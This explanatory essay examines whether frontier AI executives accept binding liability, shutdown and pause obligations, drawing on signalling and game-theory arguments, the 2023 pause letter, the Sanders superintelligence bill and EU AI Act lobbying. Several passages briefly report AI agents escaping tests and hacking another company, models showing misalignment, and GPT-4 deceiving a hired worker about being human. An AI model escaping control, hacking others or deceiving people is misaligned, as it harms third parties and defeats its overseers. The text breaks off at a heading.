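# AI executives' willingness to accept binding liability, shutdown and pause obligations

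## Binding obligations, and how supporting or resisting them can be evidence

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of their leaders have said that such models could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and some have asked governments to regulate them. A binding obligation is a duty that a court or regulator can enforce against an unwilling company. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed many such duties, and the developers have supported some, opposed others and negotiated changes to several more. These responses are evidence about which legal limits the leaders would accept and whether they believe their own warnings.

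Five companies matter most here. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He remains its chair and is chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk controls xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta.

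### Liability, shutdown and pause

Tort liability is the duty to compensate people for harm one has wrongfully caused, and injured people enforce it by suing. The ordinary standard is negligence, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, the care a sensible party would take in its place. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful.

Suppose a safety test costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The test saves $25 million on average, so it is worth running. Under negligence, a developer that skips the test pays for an accident only if a court later finds that a sensible company would have run it, and with a new technology there may be no settled practice to guide the court. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident either way, so it has a reason to run the test before anyone has defined reasonable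 care. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that liability in general can encourage the best precautions rather than merely reasonable ones, and can work while people still disagree about the size of the risk.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* concludes that AI is already exposed to ordinary tort law, even though software has mostly escaped it in practice. Its sequel, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, warns that full exposure could halt the software industry's growth. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei accepts liability for failures of reasonable care, a negligence standard much weaker than strict liability, and says that obeying an AI statute should not shield a company from lawsuits.

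How much a developer expects to pay under a liability law depends partly on how likely it thinks the harm is. If the law covers only catastrophes, a company convinced that catastrophe is nearly impossible should expect to pay almost nothing beyond legal and paperwork costs, while a company that puts the chance at 10% should expect to pay a huge amount, though never more than its assets. Liability also can't be enforced after human extinction, which is one reason to want other kinds of obligation as well.

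A shutdown duty requires a developer to stop running a model it has already built. Revenue from that model ends immediately, but most of the developer's costs continue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes billions for computing capacity while its customers can leave at any time. (An S-1 is the document a company files before selling shares to the public.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

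A pause halts the training or release of models above some level of capability, while the company goes on selling its existing ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts a pause, which applies to a company's next model, with a June 2026 federal order that suspended two existing Anthropic models. The main disadvantage of pausing is losing ground to competitors, which depends almost entirely on whether they pause too. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

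### Laws and promises

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company can change or break without legal penalty. In late September 2026, the leading developers signed one at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

When a promise becomes law, the company can no longer drop it when circumstances change, but it also loses less by keeping it, because competitors have to comply too. Amodei gave competitors' compliance as a reason for wanting legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

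How much a statute demands can depend on its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. A company whose models fall below the threshold can endorse a strict law without being bound by it. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations; the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the government later dropped, used 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that it becomes rougher as better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation.

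Another such detail is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. An executive who asks for "one national standard" may be asking for more regulation or less, depending on what the standard contains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds the case for federal rules strongest in model development, which is a national industry, but doubts that blanket preemption is needed. Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Any endorsement of a federal bill has to be weighed against the state duties the bill would remove.

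### What support is worth as evidence

Scholars of war and diplomacy have long studied how to judge sincerity from outside. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper in that field, starts from the problem that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know when others can see a motive to mislead. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has applied these ideas to AI, asking how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. The usual answer is a costly signal, an act that is evidence of a belief because its burden would deter most people who don't hold that belief.

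Suppose 50 of 100 leaders sincerely fear catastrophe, and 60% of them back a bill that would burden their companies, compared with 20% of the others. The bill then has 30 sincere backers and 10 insincere ones, so a leader who backs it has a 75% chance of being sincere. Of the 60 opponents, 20 are sincere, or 33%. If the leaders are instead asked to endorse a slogan that commits them to nothing, such as "AI must be safe", and 90% of the sincere leaders and 70% of the others do so, endorsement raises the chance that a leader is sincere from 50% to only 56%.

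| Act (all numbers illustrative) | Share of sincere leaders who do it | Share of others who do it | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs the costly bill | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Opposes the costly bill | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| Endorses the slogan | 90% | 70% | 56% |

Only the ratio between the two groups' rates of support matters. The odds of sincerity start at 1 to 1, and backing the bill multiplies them by 60/20, or three. If a second endorsement were independent of the first, it would triple the odds again and raise the probability of sincerity to 90%, but endorsements by the same company are rarely independent.

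People will disagree about what percentages of sincere and insincere leaders would back the bill, and several things can narrow the gap between the two. Endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing commits a company to little more than a slogan does. A bill may also hurt smaller competitors more than the company endorsing it, and the White House adviser David Sacks accuses Amodei's proposals of this kind of regulatory capture. If that motive led half of the insincere leaders to back the bill, support would raise the probability that a leader is sincere to only about 55%. The example also treats sincerity as a single trait, when a leader may honestly fear catastrophe and still put the company first.

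In its S-1 prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The State of AI, a website, argues that this deserves more weight than years of public warnings, which had been good for the brand, because a company is legally accountable for what it tells investors. That seems only half right, because a company is in more legal danger for leaving out a risk than for listing a remote one, and so has reason to use gloomy language in a prospectus. Mowshowitz also reads the document as playing down the danger compared with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

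### Refusing to pause alone

Leaders often say they would slow down if others did. This is conditional support, a willingness to accept a limit only if rivals must accept it too. A leader who truly fears catastrophe could well take this position, though it may sometimes be an excuse.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each run by such a leader, and each company can pause or race. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking listed first. The numbers are again illustrative.

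| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both leaders like a joint pause best and pausing alone least, because the rival would keep creating the danger while the company that paused lost its customers and its influence over the outcome. Each leader should therefore do whatever they expect the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If each leader would instead most like to race while the other pauses, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry in those terms. In both games, the two leaders prefer pausing together to racing together.

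A leader who sees little danger prefers a race in which everyone is reckless to one in which everyone is careful. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how this preference can depend on beliefs about risk. Ignoring the risk of ruin, each player gets 2 for a round in which both are reckless and 1 for a round in which both are careful. Over the whole race, two careful players expect 59 points each, while two reckless players each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Mutual recklessness therefore has the lower expected payoff once the chance of ruin exceeds about 13%.

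A law that binds both companies removes the two outcomes in which only one pauses, so they either pause together or race together. A leader who fears catastrophe should prefer the pause, so refusing such a law is fairly strong evidence that the leader's stated fear is not sincere. Refusing to pause alone is weak evidence of this. If 95% of sincere leaders and 99% of the others would refuse to pause alone, a refusal lowers the probability that a leader is sincere from 50% to 49%.

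The developers' position is mostly conditional. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to taking one step on its own, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and wrote that the other steps need coordination across the industry or between governments. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 the same way. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. Anthropic has slowed down a little, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The delay is a real sacrifice, but a small, voluntary one that the company could end at any time.

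A model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) suggests that competition is a weaker excuse for racing when a leader professes a very high risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed of development while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally grows more likely as the gap widens. When the danger is low, racing is the stable outcome. In a middle range, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, so two leaders with the same fears could act differently depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, mutual racing is no longer stable but pacing is, even without a law requiring it. The firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that caring about the wider losses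 would make pacing easier still.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh, finding that racing can be rational even when a catastrophe would ruin everyone. The results differ largely because Fudenberg and Koh's model lets both firms go on earning, while in this one the winner takes nearly everything. It is not obvious which model fits the AI industry better. Several companies have stayed close together so far, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems with little human help), and a leader who believes this would see the race as close to winner-take-all.

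Support for a general pause is also stronger evidence when it comes from a company that is behind in the race, because a pause tends to keep the leaders ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, stresses that Anthropic was already winning when Amodei called for a slowdown.

### Innocent reasons to oppose a bill

A sincere leader may oppose even a law that covers every company in the country, most simply because it would not reduce the risk. It might regulate the wrong models or take up safety staff's time with paperwork. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a broader version of this objection to a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks careful companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

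Executives may also resist an obligation because it is poorly drafted, even if its aim is sound. The National Law Review has published the argument that rules written around today's models could soon be obsolete or could hinder safer designs. AEI's *The Risks of AI Specific Liability Regimes* contends that special penalties for using AI would deter adoption and favour rich companies over start-ups. A rich company that objects to the penalties on the grounds that they favour rich companies may be acting on principle, or it may expect the penalties to outweigh the advantage.

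Flaws like these weaken the evidence. If a bill is so poor that only 30% of sincere leaders would back it, against 20% of the others, opposition lowers the earlier 50% figure only to 47%. The content of each bill therefore matters as much as the list of companies against it, and so does what a company offers instead. A company that objects mainly to the drafting can propose wording that keeps the duty enforceable. If lawmakers adopt that wording and the company still opposes the bill, the drafting was probably not its main objection.

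The remaining excuse is foreign competition, which is probably the most serious one for resisting a pause. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States paused and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, which would in time overtake the American ones. On this argument, a country that pauses under a national law is in the same position in the payoff table as a company that pauses alone. The argument is much weaker against liability. A Chinese company that sells its model in California can face the same lawsuit as an American one, although collecting damages from it, or from whoever released a freely downloadable model, would be harder.

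## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest model on the market, the Future of Life Institute published the first widely noticed request for a pause, an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute is a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange one quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for rules making companies liable for harm from AI, as Fortune (2023) reported.

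The request was fairly narrow. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that AI research in general could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market. A company that complied would have lost up to half a year on its next model. The letter also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and added, "That point is now."

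More than 31,000 people eventually signed the pause letter. The institute's newsletter listed Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories. Musk and Emad Mostaque, who then ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not.

### Why the leaders declined

The 2023 letter asked for a joint halt, so an executive could sign it without offering to pause alone. Fear of losing ground to rivals is therefore a poor explanation for declining to sign, and Altman and Hassabis gave other reasons.

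Altman told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the letter lacked the technical nuance to say where a pause should fall. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. In May he told a Senate subcommittee that the company had no plans to start within six months. If so, OpenAI already planned to do roughly what the letter asked, and Altman was rejecting the commitment more than the delay. His complaint about missing detail had merit, because "more powerful than GPT-4" specifies no test and no amount of computation. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so an inspector would have had nothing to measure against.

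Hassabis objected more strongly. He later said that he didn't sign the pause letter because "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He argued that a pause by the signatories alone would achieve nothing, because the whole world would have to stop, including China, and he asked who would have monitored that. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium, and when it ended a lone programmer might have the power of a data centre at home.

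The monitoring problem was real, and the letter offered no solution to it. The other objections are weaker. The letter called on every lab to stop, and on governments to step in if they didn't, so it did not propose a halt by the signatories alone. Chips also improve far less in six months than in ten years. Hassabis's objection about chips would be stronger if it assumed that the six-month pause might be extended repeatedly, but the letter did not call for extensions.

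Musk signed the letter while he was starting a competitor. Nevada records show that he incorporated xAI on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the letter's date, and he announced the company in July. The letter set a ceiling at the level of the leading model, so a newcomer could have spent the six months catching up without violating it. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* that by June Musk was admitting he had never expected the companies to comply. He had warned about AI for years and may well have meant it, but his signature is weak evidence either way because he gave up nothing by signing and expected the proposal to fail.

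The same ceiling would have given Google and Anthropic a chance to catch up, since their public models also trailed GPT-4. Their leaders declined to sign anyway, which is some evidence that their reasons weren't purely commercial. But either company may have had a larger model planned for that summer, so commercial interest alone could still explain the refusal.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. The statement contained no proposed law, responsible party or date, so it did not require signatories to change what they were doing.

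Signing had some downside for the three men, since it put them on record as taking extinction seriously and let anyone arguing for stricter rules quote them. Still, a leader who privately thought the danger remote could have signed to gain goodwill or to have a say when governments wrote the rules. Within ten weeks of passing over the pause letter, which would have constrained their companies, the three endorsed a warning that would not. A sincere person could do both, by believing in the danger but thinking the letter a bad remedy. But the statement adds very little to what one could already learn from interviews.

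### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement that was shorter than its 2023 letter but demanded much more. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The preamble noted that many leading companies had said they aimed to build it within a decade.

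Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the statement's signatories. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The number of signatures passed 50,000 early on and later exceeded 134,000. In polling commissioned by the institute and cited in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo.

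Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign the 2025 superintelligence statement. None of them seems to have explained why, so their absence does not show whether they oppose the ban. A leader might have thought the ban unenforceable, objected to its conditions, or never considered signing.

The 2025 prohibition would last until someone showed that its two conditions held, whereas the 2023 pause would have expired unless renewed. That puts the burden of proof on the companies. They would find it hard to meet, because the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, and two of the most eminent scientists in the field had just signed in favor of the prohibition. For a company whose declared goal is superintelligence, endorsing the statement would have meant giving up that goal indefinitely. A signature from one of the five executives would therefore have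 been strong evidence of sincere fear, but the lack of one is much less informative because most people in that job would have declined to sign whatever they believed.

### "If everyone else stopped"

In January 2026, interviewers at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked two of the leaders directly about a joint pause. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, in an exchange reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

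Advocates of AI safety applauded the answer. The journalist Robert Wright, in his newsletter, which New Savanna quoted, called it "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree soon. Wright is right that the answer committed Hassabis to nothing, but it was still a concession, because a leader who thought racing was good for the world would have said no. Hassabis had also dismissed the 2023 letter outright.

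Amodei spoke with Hassabis at the same meeting, in a discussion the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast. Amodei expected AI to be better than humans at everything within perhaps one to two years, while Hassabis expected it in five to ten. Amodei said he would prefer the slower timeline. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, replied, "Well, you could just slow down," Amodei said they couldn't, because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination.

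Amodei's condition is more specific than Hassabis's, so it is easier to hold him to. If Washington did cut off the chips, observers could check whether Anthropic then slowed down. But the condition depends on a government decision that Anthropic doesn't control and that would hurt Chinese competitors before it required anything of Anthropic. "Me and Demis" also leaves out OpenAI, xAI and Meta, any of which could have undone a bargain between the two.

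By the summer both companies had made more concrete proposals. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had proposed ways to coordinate pauses if AI systems became too powerful. In July Hassabis published a plan for a standards body led by the United States. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the testing proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it to be sold in the United States, including foreign models and open-weight ones (free for anyone to download and run). Semafor reported that the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown if the tests uncovered major risks.

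The second stage of this plan would be a binding obligation that could block Google's own products, so proposing it risks more than saying "I think so". But the plan gives no date for the change from voluntary to compulsory, and because the test comes before release, a developer could keep training stronger models for its own use while it waited for the result.

### Senator Sanders's pause and ban

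Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, asked for far more. On 10 August 2026 Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg telling them to pause AI development, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had then reported escapes of their own. Like the drafters of the 2023 letter, Sanders quoted the companies' own words:

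- In 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.
- In 2025 Meta had said that it would "stop development" of a frontier AI that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger.
- OpenAI had said the same year that it would "halt further development" at a "critical" level of capability until strong safeguards were in place.

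Sanders declared that AI had reached that level. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026) pointed out that each company decides for itself whether its threshold has been crossed, which weakens his argument. None of the three CEOs had replied publicly when that article appeared, but it came out the same day Axios published the letter, so their silence doesn't mean much.

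The companies' actions over the following days are better documented than anything they said to Sanders. OpenAI had already slowed the release of its model Astra because its tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities. On 18 August it announced a pause in some of its work, and Altman said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that neither company was stopping. Like Anthropic's six-week delay, OpenAI's partial pause was voluntary, and no evidence links it to Sanders's letter.

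Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists the penalties as up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

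The bill's summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The 2025 statement set a higher bar, outperforming all humans on nearly everything. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that day that the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Read literally, the ban could have required OpenAI to shut down a product already on sale, as well as limiting future models.

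Some employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, according to Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026). No chief executive of a frontier developer appears to have answered it directly. Altman had met Sanders in June, mainly to discuss public ownership of AI companies, and Sanders's spokesman said that Altman committed to none of the senator's main requests. Amodei came closest to an answer in a September essay that called for slower progress but specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026) reported that some lawmakers responded by demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

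Even outright opposition to this bill would reveal little about a leader's fears, because someone who dreaded catastrophe could still object to a permanent ban with such a broad definition. Support would also have revealed little, because the bill had almost no chance of passing a Republican Congress and backing it would have committed a leader to little.

### Was there anything to do with the time in 2023?

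In the same essay, Amodei wrote that the pause originally proposed "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. In his view, studying them to learn how to control later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

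This is mostly persuasive as a claim about laboratory research. If a six-month halt in 2023 had delayed every later model by six months, researchers would have gained half a year with GPT-4 but no extra time with the models of 2026, because the successors to those models would also have arrived six months later. Researchers could have learned something from the extra time with GPT-4, though probably less than from a month with a 2026 model. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model told a hired worker that it was a person with poor eyesight, to get help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Anthropic was already studying the inner workings of models at the time, though Amodei said at Davos that its early safety research was "very theoretical" and that evidence of bad behaviour built up later.

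Amodei also deserves some credit for consistency. The promise that Sanders quoted against Anthropic comes from the same year as the pause letter, and it tied a pause to what models could do rather than to a date. Someone could support that condition and still think March 2023 was too early to pause.

But the letter did say what to do with the time, and most of its proposals did not involve experiments on models. It called on labs and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, and on outside experts to audit compliance. It asked developers to help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, build auditing and certification systems, establish liability for harm and fund safety research. Within three weeks the institute had published policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. The best reply to Amodei is that auditing and regulatory bodies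 take years to set up, and that work can begin before the dangerous models exist. Amodei's own 2026 plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company and moves on to common safety standards, both similar to items on the 2023 list.

Amodei's warnings at the time strengthen the reply. In July 2023, four months after the letter, he told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. Given that forecast, it made sense to start building institutions in 2023, even if that was a poor time to study misaligned agents.

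A stronger objection to the letter is that companies and governments might not have used the six months that way. They could have started on every item without a pause, and legislatures seldom finish anything in half a year. Political will may also depend on the models themselves, since the incidents of summer 2026 moved senators and chief executives in a way that forecasts had not. A pause might have created some of that urgency by showing that the companies took the danger seriously enough to stop, and it would have tested whether a joint halt could be verified while the stakes were still low. The benefit of one six-month pause would probably have been modest, and so would the disruption, at least to OpenAI, if Altman was right that it had no plans to train GPT-5 in that time.

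## Lobbying over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, European lawmakers were already working on the AI Act, which could impose binding obligations on the same companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, had proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each drew up amendments, and the three institutions reached a deal in December 2023 after months of closed negotiations called trilogues. Meanwhile, the companies told officials which duties they would accept, often in papers that became public only through freedom of information requests.

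### The maker or the user

The Commission's draft regulated uses of AI. A system for screening job applicants, for example, counted as "high-risk" and faced strict requirements such as transparency and human oversight. But a general-purpose model (later also called a "foundation model" by lawmakers) has no single use. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2022, could write a poem or rank job applicants. The Commission at first left such models out because "only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes quoted in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed some duties for the makers of general-purpose systems as well.

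Suppose a recruitment firm builds a screening tool on GPT-3, and the tool gives women lower scores. A law that covers only uses would require the firm to find and fix the bias, even though it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the law also covered makers, OpenAI would have to look for such problems before selling the model, although it can't foresee every use. The choice matters even more for catastrophic risks. Building a biological weapon isn't a business use, so a law limited to business uses would leave only the criminal responsible.

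### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published the paper in TIME the following June. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, while conceding that customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company made several requests:

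- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work.
- Developers should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.
- Some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should not count as high-risk.

OpenAI also called its existing safeguards "industry-leading" and seemed to suggest that they were reason enough not to apply the high-risk label. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the company boasted about its safety measures but objected to making them a legal minimum.

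The paper is only weak evidence about Altman's fear of catastrophe. OpenAI sent it two months before ChatGPT came out, and lawmakers had designed the high-risk category mainly for harms like discrimination and unsafe products. A leader who feared extinction could have thought that category was the wrong tool, and the request for faster safety updates was reasonable. Leufer's criticism still has merit, because a company that wanted binding rules could have proposed some. A Commission official recalled that at the June meeting OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

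Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In a letter to the Czech government, the Council's next chair, Microsoft said the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. Corporate Europe Observatory also reported that an alliance of small technology firms had advised its members not to sign an industry letter making this argument. If the makers of models had no duties, the smaller companies building products with those models would bear the cost of compliance.

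### Altman's threat to leave

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Eight days later, in London, he said that the current draft of the AI Act "would be overregulating". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* quotes him as adding, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He cited "technical limits to what's possible". DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that by 26 May he was writing that OpenAI had no plans to leave Europe.

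The two positions are compatible in principle, since a licence for a handful of extremely capable models is narrower than rules for every general-purpose model. But Altman welcomed an American agency that was only an idea and attacked a European draft that Parliament was about to vote on. The threat is weaker evidence of what he would accept. It lasted two days, and he had already told Reuters he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back", so he may have been bargaining.

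Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. It created a separate set of duties for foundation models, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material, rather than treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category, which is some evidence that the company would accept duties on model makers if they were lighter than the high-risk rules.

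### The top tier

In the trilogues that followed, the companies proposed detailed changes to the text. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its proposed wording beside the three institutions' versions. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), which draws on documents released by the Swedish government and others, describes these requests.

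In October negotiators considered a top tier for "very capable foundation models", whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood". Makers of these models would have had to undergo regular outside vetting and independent audits, and to have a strong plan for reducing risks. Microsoft argued for covering only the most capable models. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier, comparing it to regulating the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing it.

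Google's request is the most revealing because the tier was aimed at the kind of system Hassabis had warned about. He signed the extinction statement in May, and less than five months later Google, his company's parent, was lobbying against the tier. The car analogy gives Google little support, since outside vetting of a finished model is quite like a crash test. Google's policy staff may have acted without consulting Hassabis, and Corporate Europe Observatory quotes no view of his on the tier. The episode is therefore better evidence of which limits Google would accept than of whether Hassabis meant what he signed.

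Anthropic appears in the same account only as a business partner of Amazon, which leaves Amodei's position on the tier unclear.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and "mandatory self-regulation"

The most serious challenge to the rules came from governments. On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected legal duties for foundation models in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under the terms set out in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would publish technical sheets on each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, and authorities could impose sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. Fortune (2023) explained that, under this plan, the law would have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

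Under "mandatory self-regulation", a developer would have had to follow a code but could have broken it once without penalty, so the duty would have been barely stronger than a voluntary commitment.

Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over the issue. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, said in an interview that when they left the room, he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%" (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

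France and Germany each had a young company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, had 22 employees. Its lobbyist, the co-founding adviser Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. O had called for more regulation of AI while in office, but by 2023 he was writing that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany's Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications rather than models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024).

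This lobbying is poor evidence of whether the leaders who had warned of catastrophe were sincere. Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha were not known for such warnings, and both had an obvious commercial reason to oppose the rules.

### What the Act requires

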